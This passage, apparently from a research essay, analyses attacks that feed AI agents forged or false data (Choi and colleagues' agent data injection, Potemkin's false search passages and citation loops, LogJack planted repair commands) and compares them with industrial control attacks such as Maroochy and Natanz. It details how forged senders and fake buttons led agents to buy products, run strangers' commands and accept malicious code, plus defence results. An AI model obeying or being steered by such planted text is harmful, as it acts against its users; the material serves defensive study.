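LogJack comes closest to passing the test. If the company's own engineers had written the repair steps, an agent with permission to fix faults would often have been right to run them. Devstral 2 justified one planted command by saying "The resolution is documented in the logs". It was mistaken about where the text came from, but it had not switched to serving the attacker. When Shah told the agents not to execute fixes, however, even a genuine repair step would not have justified disobeying. Llama's 30 per cent rate under that instruction therefore clearly fails the test, while its 86.2 per cent rate when fixes were allowed includes some cases that pass and some that fail.

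Experiments suggest that an agent that obeys an attacker often completes the user's task too. Under one style of attack in Mou and colleagues' simulated environments, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 85.7 per cent on the users' tasks and 73.3 per cent on the attackers'. Those figures add up to 159, so it must have completed at least part of both tasks in more than half of the runs. Attacks can still make agents worse at the user's task. In *ANGLER*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that attacks cut web agents' success on users' tasks from 61.9 to 44.4 per cent, although this figure includes attacks that altered the user's own instruction. An agent that completes both tasks may be more dangerous than one that abandons the user's, because the user gets the expected result and has no reason to check what else the agent did.

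Instruction injection therefore fits "correct execution" only loosely. An agent that never took orders from strangers would be safe from the EchoLeak email, even if it believed everything the email said. But it could still do harm if planted text gave no orders and instead misinformed it about something the user's task depended on.

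## Forged senders and authors: the 2026 study of agent data injection

Choi and colleagues published their study of agent data injection in July 2026. In these attacks, an AI agent keeps working on the user's task, but planted text misleads it about a fact its tools would normally establish, such as who sent an email or which button is which on a web page. In the main experiment, one model resisted nearly every hidden instruction but fell for about half of these attacks.

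### Trusted and untrusted data

Most tool results mix trusted and untrusted data. The tool itself supplies the trusted data, such as the address an email came from or the name of the person who posted a comment. Outsiders write the untrusted data, such as the body of the email. A stranger can write "I am your manager" in the body, but that doesn't change the address the mail system recorded. Trusted data also includes the agent's history of which tools it has called and what they returned.

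An ordinary email program stores the address and the body separately and follows exact rules to tell them apart. A language model relies only on learned patterns to separate them, so it can mistake part of the body for a separate message with its own sender. Choi and colleagues found that models made this mistake even with crude imitations of a message that ordinary software would have treated as plain text.

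The difference from instruction injection can be put in symbols. Let *I* be the agent's instructions, *T* its trusted data and *U* its untrusted data, and let *M*(*I*, *T*, *U*) be what the model does when it has all three. The attacker can only add planted text *p* to *U*. In an instruction injection, the model behaves as if *p* belonged to its instructions:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *p*) ≈ *M*(*I* + *p*, *T*, *U*).

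In a data injection, it behaves as if *p* belonged to its trusted data:

*M*(*I*, *T*, *U* + *p*) ≈ *M*(*I*, *T* + *p*, *U*).

The left-hand sides are identical because the attacker adds text to the same place in both attacks. In the second formula the instructions don't change, so the agent keeps doing what the user asked. Many defences against prompt injection try to keep planted text out of *I*, but they may do nothing to keep it out of *T* even when they succeed completely.

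An ordinary lie doesn't fit the second formula. If a stranger's email falsely says that a meeting has moved to Friday and the agent believes it, the agent has accepted untrusted data without mistaking it for trusted data. Data injection in the broad sense includes such lies, but Choi and colleagues studied only forgeries of trusted data.

### An email that seems to come from a colleague

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay any invoices that her colleague Maria has approved. A stranger emails an invoice with planted text that leads the agent to believe Maria sent and approved it, so the agent pays. That would have been right if Maria had sent the email, but the agent might well have refused had it known a stranger wrote it.

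In tests by Choi and colleagues, the assistants ChatGPT and Claude both named the wrong sender when the user asked who had sent a message. These tests did not demonstrate the payment. In a similar test on the workplace chat service Slack, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code attributed an ordinary member's message to the channel's administrator.

Telling an agent to act only on messages from certain people is a sensible precaution against hidden instructions, but it depends on the agent knowing who wrote each message. This attack falsifies that information.

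### What happened in browser and coding agents

The researchers also attacked browser agents, which read and click on web pages for a user, and coding agents, which read, write and run software.

| Type of agent | What the user asked for | What the agent wrongly believed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | A summary of product reviews | A button would show more of a review | Clicked a button that bought the product |
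| Coding | The fix recommended by a project's maintainer | The maintainer had written a stranger's comment | Ran the stranger's command on the user's computer |
| Coding | A review of a proposed change, and its acceptance if sound | It had already examined the change and found it harmless | Accepted malicious code into the project |

The browser attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. Choi, the study's first author, writes in a short account, *Agent Data Injection*, that the attack required only a fake review, which anyone with an ordinary account could post. Both coding attacks worked on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI.

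*Agent Data Injection*, an analysis by the Vietnamese technology company FPT IS, reports that after placing the order, Claude in Chrome recognised that a planted review had tricked it. It refused to click "OK", but the purchase had already gone through and the button only closed the receipt.

Asking the user for approval did not reliably help. The coding agents requested permission before they ran a command or accepted a change, but their explanations repeated the false claim, for example that the maintainer had suggested the command. In the study, Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click but did not identify the button. In the arrangement FPT IS describes, the user instead approved a plan before the agent had read the page. Much like the operators at Natanz, users in both cases depended on the deceived system for the information they needed to catch the mistake. A programmer could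 have found the malicious code by opening the proposed change outside the agent, but that would have meant doing the review themselves.

### How often the models were fooled

Choi and colleagues also measured the weakness separately from any product. They gave tool results to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all from the second half of 2025, and asked simple questions, such as who had written the first comment or how many events a calendar held. They counted an attack as successful if the model's answer contained the forged data.

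On structured records, such as emails, calendar entries and lists of files, the attacks' success rates ranged from 31.3 per cent against Gemini 3 Pro to 43.3 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash. On web page data, the rates varied much more, from 33.3 per cent against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to 100 per cent against GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini. The rate was 60 per cent against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 93.3 per cent against Gemini 3 Flash.

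The web figures are rough. They are all multiples of one fifteenth, so each model was probably tested on only 15 attacks, and one more successful attack would have raised its rate by almost seven percentage points. Still, the figures show that skill at reading web pages gave little protection, since every model answered at least 97.8 per cent of the web questions correctly when there was no attack.

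One browser agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, had resisted the false-button attack. It identified the buttons on a page by random codes, whereas the three vulnerable agents used predictable numbers. The researchers tried the same idea on the six models by adding a random six-character code to the labels of trusted data. Attacks on structured records then succeeded at most 3 per cent of the time. Attacks on web pages never succeeded without the right code, but succeeded 60 to 100 per cent of the time with it.

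The protection on web pages therefore depends on keeping the code secret. If each character can be any of 26 letters or 10 digits, the number of possible codes is

36⁶ ≈ 2.2 billion,

so a guess has almost no chance as long as the codes are random and change often.

The researchers also tried removing characters from outsiders' text that a model might mistake for the edge of a record. This cut the attacks' success rate to at most 3 per cent on structured records and 26.7 per cent on web pages. But outsiders' text often includes web links and file names that the agent needs, and removing the characters damaged them. Accuracy without an attack fell from above 81 per cent to about 70 per cent on structured records, and from nearly perfect to between 67 and 81 per cent on web pages.

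### Why defences against hidden instructions missed the forgeries

The main experiment tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where agents handle email, chat, files, banking and travel. Choi and colleagues wrote 108 data injections and compared them with the 935 instruction injections already in AgentDojo.

Data injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 far more often than instruction injections did. Only 0.2 per cent of the instruction injections succeeded with no added defence, and between 0.0 and 0.7 per cent with the various defences in place.

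| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | Relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Looks for planted instructions in tool results | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Judges whether the agent's actions suit the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | Plans the task before reading outside material | 40.7% |
| Random codes | Marks trusted data with codes outsiders can't predict | 28.7% |
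| CaMeL, without data tracking | Keeps outside material from the model that chooses actions | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | Also tracks where data came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Restricts which actions the agent may take | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Also tracks the indirect influence of outside data | 0% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 detected 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contained no instructions to detect. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a person. It gave the right reason for only one referral, so the person would usually have been looking for the wrong problem.

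An example in *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) shows why a check on the agent's actions can fail. A user wants noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The attacker's restaurant has a rating of 3.9 and a rival has 4.5. If the attacker's listing contains an instruction to choose the attacker's restaurant, the check blocks the purchase because the user never asked for that. If the listing instead gets the agent to treat the rating as 4.9, the check approves the purchase because it fits the user's request given that rating. *PIPES* proposes screening each part of a tool result according to who supplied it.

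Random codes stopped forgeries that depended on imitating a particular piece of trusted data, but a false item in a list could still fool the agent. For example, the agent might count a fake transaction in an account's total even though the transaction lacked the right code.

Only the strict version of CaMeL, which separates data flows by design, stopped every attack. A bug made the normal version lose track of where some data came from, so it blocked fewer attacks than intended. With no attack under way, the agent completed 36.5 per cent of its tasks under the strict version, compared with 86.5 per cent with no added defence. It completed 83.3 per cent with random codes and 81.4 per cent with Progent, but each of these defences let through more than a fifth of the attacks.

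The results probably exaggerate the contrast between the two kinds of attack. AgentDojo's instruction injections had been public since 2024, so developers had time to train models against them, while the data injections were new. Shah's experiment with planted repairs suggests that less familiar instructions can still work, although it did not include GPT-5.2. The researchers also ran the full comparison on only one model. But the explanation for the filters' failure doesn't depend on the exact rates, because a filter that looks for orders has nothing to detect when the planted text only misstates who wrote something.

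### What the vendors did

The researchers reported the attacks in January 2026, six months before they published. According to FPT IS, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all confirmed the attacks were valid, while Nanobrowser did not respond. In mid-July, Choi told the news site The Hacker News that the team had "not been informed of any fix, whether shipped or planned".

So a vendor could have changed something without telling the team. But when the team repeated the attack on Claude in Chrome in July, six months after reporting the problem, it still worked with two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

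Anthropic took Claude in Chrome out of beta in late August. GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that the released version has built-in defences against prompt injection. This description is too general to show whether the false-button attack still works, since Llama Prompt Guard 2, which also defends against prompt injection, missed every forgery in the study.

### Whether the agents acted correctly

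Agent data injection is the clearest pure case of this kind of attack on AI agents. The attacker adds text where outsiders are allowed to write and changes nothing else. Each harmful action would have been right if what the agent believed had been true. For example, opening the rest of a review is reasonable when summarising it, and a user who asks for the maintainer's fix wants the agent to run the command the maintainer recommends.

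One could object that the tool results were never false. The mail system correctly reported the real sender and the planted text as part of the body, and the agent misread the report. In the tank example, the gauge would correctly send 2.9 m but the controller would register 1.9 m, and an engineer would blame the controller. FPT IS argues that "the model misunderstands nothing" because the forgery is complete before the text reaches it. This claim is hard to reconcile with Choi and colleagues' explanation, in which the model's interpretation differs from the tool's record.

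The objection is a good reason to blame the agent's design, but it doesn't make the case mixed, because the attacker neither alters the agent's logic nor gives it orders. The maintainer example comes close, since the stranger's comment recommends a command. But the agent runs it because the user told it to follow the maintainer. The researchers confirmed that the coding agents generally refused the same command when they recognised that it came from a stranger.

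Unlike the tank's controller, which never received the true level, an AI agent has already received the true sender's address. A design that reliably marks trusted data could therefore prevent much of the harm without giving the agent any new information, as the random codes in ChatGPT Atlas did for buttons.

### From demonstrations to real attacks

All the published results come from the researchers' own tests. FPT IS found no reports of criminals using the attack. As with hidden instructions, though, a real attack could go unrecognised, because the records might show only that the user's agent placed an order or accepted some code.

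The study also assumes that the attacker knows how the agent's software arranges its data. An attacker can learn this fairly easily for products that run on the user's own computer, by installing a copy and examining it. For formats that exist only on the vendor's servers, the researchers had to get the model to reveal them. This worked for several products, but they say success is not guaranteed, and a vendor could change the format afterwards.

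The harm also depends on what else the agent consults. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) tested whether false warnings could make agents abandon a task. When each warning was accurately labelled with its source, the three models gave up in 0, 27 and 0 per cent of runs. When the attacker forged the label, they gave up in 0, 20 and 7 per cent, so the forgery made little difference. The agents could check an official record to see whether the task was approved, and they did so in the logs that the researchers inspected.

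When the attacker could change the official record, the models gave up in 93 to 100 per cent of runs, which was right because the record no longer showed approval. A second record therefore protects an agent much as the float switch protects the tank, as long as the agent checks it and the attacker can't write to it. The agent that summarised product reviews had no comparable record showing what the button would do.

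## False search results and citations: the Potemkin experiments

In agent data injection, the tool returns an accurate record and the model misreads it. Zhan and colleagues at Imperial College London studied a simpler attack, in which the tool result itself is false. They reported in April 2026 that, in about 11,000 test runs, a single false passage among ten search results often changed an agent's conclusion.

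The Potemkin researchers call this kind of attack adversarial environmental injection. The attacker deceives an agent only by altering what its tools return while it works, and supplies false evidence without giving orders. The definition excludes attacks that change the world while the tools stay accurate, such as the hole in the tank's wall.

The researchers built a program, Potemkin, that sits between an agent and its tools and can alter each result before the agent receives it. Real attackers would more likely publish pages that rank highly in a search engine or add documents to a database that accepts contributions.

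### The two tests

In the search test, agents judged 150 claims as true or false. The claims came from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checkers have already assessed. Agents received ten search passages, of which one, three or five were false. For example, AVeriTeC lists as false the claim that New Zealand's 2020 abortion law allows controversial methods. GPT-4o judged this claim true with high confidence after reading a planted passage in the style of a news agency.

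The main measure, the drift rate, leaves out cases in which the agent declined to decide:

drift rate = wrong verdicts ÷ (wrong verdicts + right verdicts).

If an agent declined to judge 30 of the 150 claims and got 48 of the other 120 wrong, its drift rate would be 40 per cent. The researchers exclude undecided cases because an agent that recognises its uncertainty has not adopted the false belief.

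In the citation test, agents wrote literature reviews using a copy of part of Semantic Scholar, a database of academic papers. To 9,878 real papers the researchers added invented ones that cited one another in loops, so that an agent following the references would return to its starting point after two, three or five steps. Each agent could make ten tool calls. It "entered" a loop if it retrieved at least one invented paper. A second measure was waste:

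waste = invented papers retrieved ÷ all papers retrieved.

Both tests are pure examples of this kind of attack. The wrong verdicts would have been correct if the planted passages had been true, and following references is a sensible way to review real papers.

### Results by agent

All the figures below are percentages. Waste covers only the runs in which an agent entered a loop.

| Agent | Wrong verdicts, no attack | One false passage in ten | Three in ten | Five in ten | Entered a loop | Waste |
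|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.0 | 29.3 | 43.3 | 36.2 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.7 | 34.7 | 50.7 | 66.2 | 74.7 | 72.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 37.3 | 54.7 | 58.0 | 94.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.8 | 71.1 | 73.2 | 76.2 | 96.1 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4 | 33.3 | 58.7 | 55.3 | 5.6 | 98.0 |
| Overall | 7.9 | 40.2 | 55.8 | 57.9 | 59.1 | 55.2 |

The first false passage caused most of the effect, and increasing the number of passages from three to five added only about two percentage points, so an attacker doesn't need to control most of what an agent finds.

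Llama's low rate of entering loops is misleading because it both retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of 450 runs. It entered a loop in 7 of those 8. Claude also followed references fairly rarely, in 110 of 447 runs, and it entered a loop in 50.9 per cent of those.

Agents returned to invented papers two or more times in only 0.9 per cent of runs, so the researchers overstate the result when they describe agents collapsing into infinite loops. Agents that entered a loop retrieved 3.8 papers on average, of which 2.0 were invented. Some agents did more serious harm by recommending invented papers to the user. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 both cited a non-existent survey of Adam, a method for training neural networks, as an important source.

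### How the wording of a passage or claim matters

False passages misled agents most often when written in a neutral news style, with a drift rate of 54.8 per cent, compared with 42.4 per cent for a formal academic style and 36.9 per cent for hedged rumours. Zhan and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust overtly persuasive text. However, the most persuasive style probably depends on the task. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents writing long research reports adopted a false conclusion more often when it came from an apparent academic paper (61.0 per cent) than from a news article (44.0 per cent).

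In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues kept each claim the same but worded it either cautiously ("results suggest") or confidently ("results prove"). Agents wrongly rejected 14.5 per cent of the true claims when the wording was cautious and 6.8 per cent when it was confident. Cautious wording helped only slightly with false claims, which agents misjudged 43.1 per cent of the time, compared with 45.7 per cent for confident wording. The researchers call this pattern the "Punishment of Honesty" and warn that an attacker could suppress a true claim just by hedging it.

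The evidence for this warning is weak. The percentages imply about 10 errors in 69 answers for cautious wording and 5 in 73 for confident wording. On a simple test that treats the answers as independent, a gap at least this large would appear more than one time in ten even if wording made no difference. Llama and DeepSeek each made three more errors with cautious wording than with confident wording, Qwen made one fewer, and GPT-4o and Claude each made the same number with both.

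### Whether resistance to one attack predicts resistance to the other

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the two weaknesses are independent, so an agent's resistance to false passages barely predicts how it will handle citation loops. They also write that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other, but their results for individual agents don't support this.

Leaving out Llama, which hardly used its tools, Claude did best on both tests and Qwen did worst on both. With one or three false passages, the four agents finish in exactly the same order on the two tests. With five, GPT-4o and DeepSeek change places. A rank correlation measures how well two orders agree:

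ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² ÷ [*n*(*n*² − 1)].

Here *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's ranks on the two tests. The result is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if they are reversed. With four agents, two of which shift by one place between the tests, it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Two unrelated orders of four agents would agree at least this well one time in six, so the result is only weak evidence that the weaknesses are linked, though it doesn't show that they are independent.

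The researchers also trained a statistical classifier to predict which attacks would succeed in one test, using features such as wording and tool use, and applied it to the other. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.55 in one direction and 0.58 in the other. These low scores suggest that different features make the two attacks succeed, which is plausible because one depends on what the agent believes and the other on whether it follows links. They don't show whether the same agents tend to resist both attacks. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend to 0.67 and 0.62, above the 0.6 threshold that the researchers had set for a shared weakness.

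### The same tests on newer models

All five models date from 2024. Zhan and colleagues repeated both tests on five models released in late 2025 and early 2026, with 100 scenarios per model in each test. Five out of ten passages were false in one test, and the loops had three steps in the other.

| Agent | Wrong verdicts (%) | Entered a loop (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3 | 58.0 |
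| GPT-5.2 | 39.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5 | 99.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1 | 83.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4 | 71.4 |
| Average | 42.5 | 72.7 |

The newer models resisted false passages better, with the average drift rate falling from 58.4 to 42.5 per cent. Their loop rate averaged 72.7 per cent, the same as for the four older models that used their tools. Claude's loop rate more than doubled between versions, perhaps because the newer model follows references more often.

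The link between the two tests is weaker here, with a rank correlation of 0.5. The two models that best resisted false passages also entered the fewest loops, but Qwen3.5, which ranked third at resisting false passages, entered a loop almost every time. Agents are therefore worth testing against both attacks, though the researchers have not shown that the weaknesses are independent.

### What changes when an agent can check

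Genuine passages usually outnumbered false ones in the Potemkin tests, but an agent that doubted a passage had no independent source to check it against, whereas industrial plants can compare independent measurements. The experiments therefore show how closely agents' answers follow what their tools return, but not whether agents would check a suspicious result if they could.

Other experiments did give agents access to true sources, and most of the agents still failed. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built small imitation internets about invented people and events, so that models could not answer from memory. When one false article appeared at the top of the first search results, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent. It was allowed up to 100 rounds of tool calls but made only 6.6 calls on average, about the same as without the false article. Accuracy among people using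 the same search tool fell only from 98 to 93 per cent, though the sample was small.

*DRNOISE* (2026) suggests that a false document can mislead an agent by leading it to stop searching too early. An agent could answer each of the study's 100 questions by combining several records, such as delivery logs and safety certificates. The researchers then added one document that directly stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 81.7 to 15.7 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 96.3 to 26.0 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 found at least one true record every time, but its average number of searches fell from 7.1 to 4.5. When the researchers gave it all the records and the false document at once, it answered 91 of the 100 questions correctly.

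A simple model in the study shows how stopping early can defeat an otherwise competent agent. Suppose the agent needs *m* more searches to disprove the false answer, and before each search it stops with probability *s*. If it always answers correctly once it has the evidence, the chance that it gives the false answer is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ.

If an agent has a 20 per cent chance of stopping before each of five searches, the chance that it stops before completing all five is about 67 per cent. In a single run, telling GPT-5.4 to verify what it found raised its score from 12 correct answers in 100 to 28. Telling it to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised the score to 67, but whoever writes that instruction must already know what sort of falsehood to expect.

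An agent may also fail to use a skill it has. Before their main experiment, Zhu and colleagues had five models check each false document using a search engine, and kept only the documents that all five identified as misleading. They then ran research agents on three of those models. The agents never reached the false conclusion without a false document, but did so in 54.7 per cent of reports when they met one. Further false documents made little difference, whereas in the Potemkin search test three false passages misled agents noticeably more often than one. Timing mattered far more than the number of documents. Agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5 per cent of reports when they met false documents at the start, but in 85.5 per cent when they met them just before writing.

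In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) reported more reassuring results. They altered up to three of ten search results to promote a product or service, and let agents run further searches, some of which returned only genuine results. Across 13 models, the attacks succeeded 13.4 per cent of the time on average, from 0 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash. In the Potemkin search test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had reached the wrong verdict 26.3 per cent of the time. The extra searches may explain part of the difference, but the Potemkin test also used more false passages, and agents may distrust an unfamiliar brand more readily than a factual claim. Claude was also too suspicious at times, rejecting a legitimate piece of software, OpenClaw, in 8 of 10 cases in a separate test with no attack.

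The lack of an independent source probably made the Potemkin agents look somewhat worse than they would in ordinary use. It doesn't explain most of the problem, because several newer models were also misled when they could have found the truth.

### False information on the open web

Attackers on the open web must compete with everything else published there. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries shown above search results did worse.

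A false claim may be more likely to fool an AI system when nobody has contradicted it yet. Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* describes how researchers made up a condition, bixonimania, and wrote fake papers about it. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini both described the condition as real. Those systems are now old, but the case shows that fake papers can mislead an AI system without anyone tampering with its tools.

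### From a false belief to a harmful action

An agent that correctly distrusts a message may still act on it. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) showed five models false notices about matters such as payments and schedule changes. Each model rated how credible a notice was and then received a user's request to act on it. When a model had rated the notice untrustworthy, it still took the harmful action in 27 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the lowest rate, and the other four were smaller open models.

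The user's request probably explains some of this, since the models took fewer harmful actions when nobody asked them to act. But asking for a rating also made them more careful, and harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average without that step. A test like Potemkin's, which asks an agent only for its verdict, could therefore underestimate the harm the same false information would cause when the agent has a payment to make.

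## How the industrial and AI records compare

Attacks on industrial plants have caused real damage, but the attackers almost always controlled some equipment directly, whether or not they also supplied false information. The cases in which attackers changed only the agent's environment involve AI agents, and so far they come from experiments. The table shows what the attackers altered in each case and any harm that followed outside a test.

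| Case | What the attacker altered | Class | Whom or what it misled | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Commands and observations | Mixed | Operators and parts of the control system | Probably about 1,000 centrifuges | Strong for the false readings, circumstantial for the damage |
| Kyiv, 2016 | Commands, with a failed attempt on the world state | Mixed | Nobody, because the relay tool failed | A 75-minute blackout | Strong for the blackout, inferred for the plan |
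| Lviv, 2024 | Firmware and, in Dragos's account, observations | Mixed | Heating controllers | Most of a day without heating | One source for the false measurements |
| United States, 2026 | Policy and observations | Mixed | Perhaps operators | Disruption and some financial loss | Good for the changes, thin for their effects |
| France, 2026 | Policy | Not an environment attack | Nobody, as far as is known | Tens of millions of euros in food, and at least 15 fires | Good |
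| EchoLeak | Observations that carried a command | Mixed | Microsoft 365 Copilot | None known | Researchers' demonstration |
| Calendar invitations | Observations that carried a command | Mixed | Gemini | None | Researchers' demonstration |
| LogJack | Observations that carried a command | Mixed | Seven of eight models | None | Controlled experiment |
| Zscaler's payment site | Observations that carried a command | Mixed | Four of 26 models in a test | No confirmed loss | Real website, unproven effect |
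| Agent data injection | Observations | Pure | Browser and coding agents, and users who approved their actions | None known | Experiments on real products |
| Potemkin | Observations | Pure | Ten models, to varying degrees | None | Controlled experiments |

In most of the industrial cases, the harm is better documented than the deception, although the reverse is true of Natanz. With AI agents, researchers can describe the deception in detail because they arranged it themselves, but there is little evidence of harm.

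### False messages in the Maroochy sewers

One of the earliest documented attacks of this kind took place in 2000 in Maroochy Shire, a district of Queensland, Australia, where the council controlled 142 sewage pumping stations by radio. Early that year, pumps stopped when they should have been running, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and stations lost contact with it.

Abrams and Weiss's *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* reconstructs what happened from court records. Vitek Boden had supervised the system's installation for the contractor Hunter Watertech, and the council had turned him down for a job. He drove around the area with a laptop, a radio and one of the contractor's station computers, sending messages to the system.

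Staff at first blamed installation errors. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the contractor reinstalled the system without success and did not log radio traffic until early February. Its investigator eventually noticed corrupting messages that carried the number of pumping station 14, although that station was working properly. He changed the real station's number to 3 so that any further message from "station 14" could be identified as false. The intruder then switched to number 1.

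This is much the same problem as a forged sender in agent data injection. The system accepted a station's number as proof of where a message came from, and Boden could choose the number. The investigator's remedy resembles the random codes that Choi and colleagues tested. However, station numbers make poor codes because an intruder can easily find another valid one.

The engineers concluded on 16 March that a person was causing the faults. Ten days later, while council workers were trying to run the pumps by hand, about 800,000 litres of raw sewage overflowed into a residential area and a tidal canal. Police caught Boden on 23 April, and a judge sentenced him to two years in prison. The council spent A$176,000 on the incident and the contractor more than A$500,000. The number of faults did not return to normal until October.

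Maroochy is a mixed case. Boden sent false data, but he also sent commands and changed the stations' settings, and neither account traces the spill specifically to a false reading.

### How often attackers falsify readings

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has published two histories of attacks on industrial control systems. Hemsley and Fisher (2018), in *History of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents*, list 23 entries up to 2017. They describe only one, Stuxnet, as showing operators false information, and their account of Maroochy omits the false messages. Grubbs, Stoddard and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution and Trends of Industrial Control System Cyber Incidents Since 2017*, add 17 entries from 2018 to 2021. Eight of these involve ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay. Others involve stolen data, direct commands or staff being unable to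 monitor their equipment, but none involves falsified readings.

If Maroochy counts, that makes two of the 40 entries. The proportion means little because the researchers chose notable incidents rather than a representative sample. They also included spying campaigns that disrupted nothing, and one entry is a magician's interruption of a wireless telegraph demonstration in 1903.

MITRE's catalogue also contains few examples of attacks using false information. Its entry *Manipulation of View* (2020), which covers false information sent to operators or controllers, lists Stuxnet and the Kyiv malware. The second is doubtful, since later analysts interpreted the relevant part of that malware as a way to operate breakers. *Unauthorized Message* (2026) has one example of false reports from equipment, Maroochy. By contrast, *Loss of View* (2020) has nine examples of attackers leaving staff unable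 to see what their equipment was doing. In one, from 2026, intruders changed the passwords on controllers at American water utilities, which could then no longer monitor equipment such as water towers.

Blinding operators is easier than deceiving them, because an attacker can wipe a computer without knowing what its screen should show. MITRE classifies the Lviv firmware change and the altered American displays of 2026 as loss of view, although both attacks may also have involved false information. By a generous count, attackers may have falsified readings or displays in five incidents at plants and utilities since 2000. The evidence is good for Natanz and Maroochy, weaker for Lviv and the American campaign, and poor for Kyiv.

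Far more attacks disrupt industry without falsifying anything. Ginter's *Consequential OT Breaches Dropped in 2025* counts 57 attacks worldwide that had physical consequences that year, a quarter fewer than in 2024. Most were ransomware. Ginter works for Waterfall Security, which sells protection for industrial networks, but Peterson's *number of cyber incidents with a physical impact down in 2025* (2026) praises the company for publishing data on each incident. Peterson also notes that the reported doubling of attacks by states and activists was from 7 to 14. According to the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, attackers in many of the most disruptive incidents of 2025 targeted supporting computers and login systems rather than tampering directly with controllers.

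Surveys can pick up incidents that never became public. According to *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026), 34 per cent of 696 practitioners in the SANS survey of November 2026 reported an incident in the past year, and 72 per cent of those incidents caused downtime. If everyone answered, about 170 respondents had an incident that caused downtime, three times Ginter's worldwide count for 2025. The periods differ, several respondents may have described the same incident, and downtime can be less serious than the consequences Ginter counts. Still, the gap suggests that many incidents stay private.

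*OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) lists ransomware and compromised logins as the most common types of incident, at 31 per cent each. Thirteen per cent of respondents said an incident had affected safety, up from 8 per cent a year earlier. Neither article reports how many incidents involved falsified readings, so the survey can't show whether falsified readings are more common in private incidents than in public ones.

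### Weiss's 17 million incidents

Joe Weiss, the engineer who co-wrote the Maroochy case study, thinks the usual lists miss nearly all control system incidents. He has kept his own database of them since 2000. He wrote in Control Global's *Control system cyber incidents are much more plentiful than people realize* (2021) that the database would contain almost 12 million incidents if he counted every affected unit separately. He raised the total to more than 17 million in ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *More Than 17 Million Control System Cyber Incidents*, with more than 34,000 deaths since the 1980s, and said that most of the incidents were malicious.

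Volkswagen cars make up more than nine-tenths of the 12 million in Weiss's 2021 figure. The company admitted in 2015 that it had fitted 11 million cars with software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution during the test. The fraud was deliberate and deceived regulators, who measured emissions accurately but while the software was reducing them. However, it was one scheme copied into many cars, and Weiss's own database had counted it as a single case.

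His definition of an incident also covers accidents. His examples include a manufacturing flaw in a pressure sensor used at nuclear plants, and security testing software that cut off communications with more than 400 electrical relays. Including accidents makes sense for an engineer who wants to prevent both, but it means the total can't be used to measure how common attacks are. Nobody else can check the total, because many of his informants gave him their cases in confidence.

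Weiss makes a better case that attacks go unrecognised. He argues that plants keep few records that would reveal tampering close to the sensors, and that engineers have almost no training in telling an attack from a malfunction. He writes that a Saudi chemical plant restarted with malicious software still in its safety system because nobody had realised that an attack had shut it down. The engineers at Maroochy likewise spent weeks looking for faults in their equipment. The public record therefore probably misses some falsified readings, but Weiss's total can't be used to estimate how many.

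### Many AI experiments, few confirmed losses

The AI record consists mostly of experiments, along with flaws that researchers reported to vendors and a few attempted attacks found on live websites and in emails. None of the attempts led to a confirmed loss. Such losses may be rare, or they may usually go undetected or unreported.

Researchers who find a flaw in a well-known assistant have good reason to publish it. A company whose assistant leaked a file has good reason to keep quiet, and may not know why the leak happened. Suppose that only one loss in 50 gets recognised and published. If 100 losses had occurred independently, the chance that none would appear in public would be

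(1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13.

A record with no confirmed losses would therefore be fairly unsurprising even after dozens of real ones.

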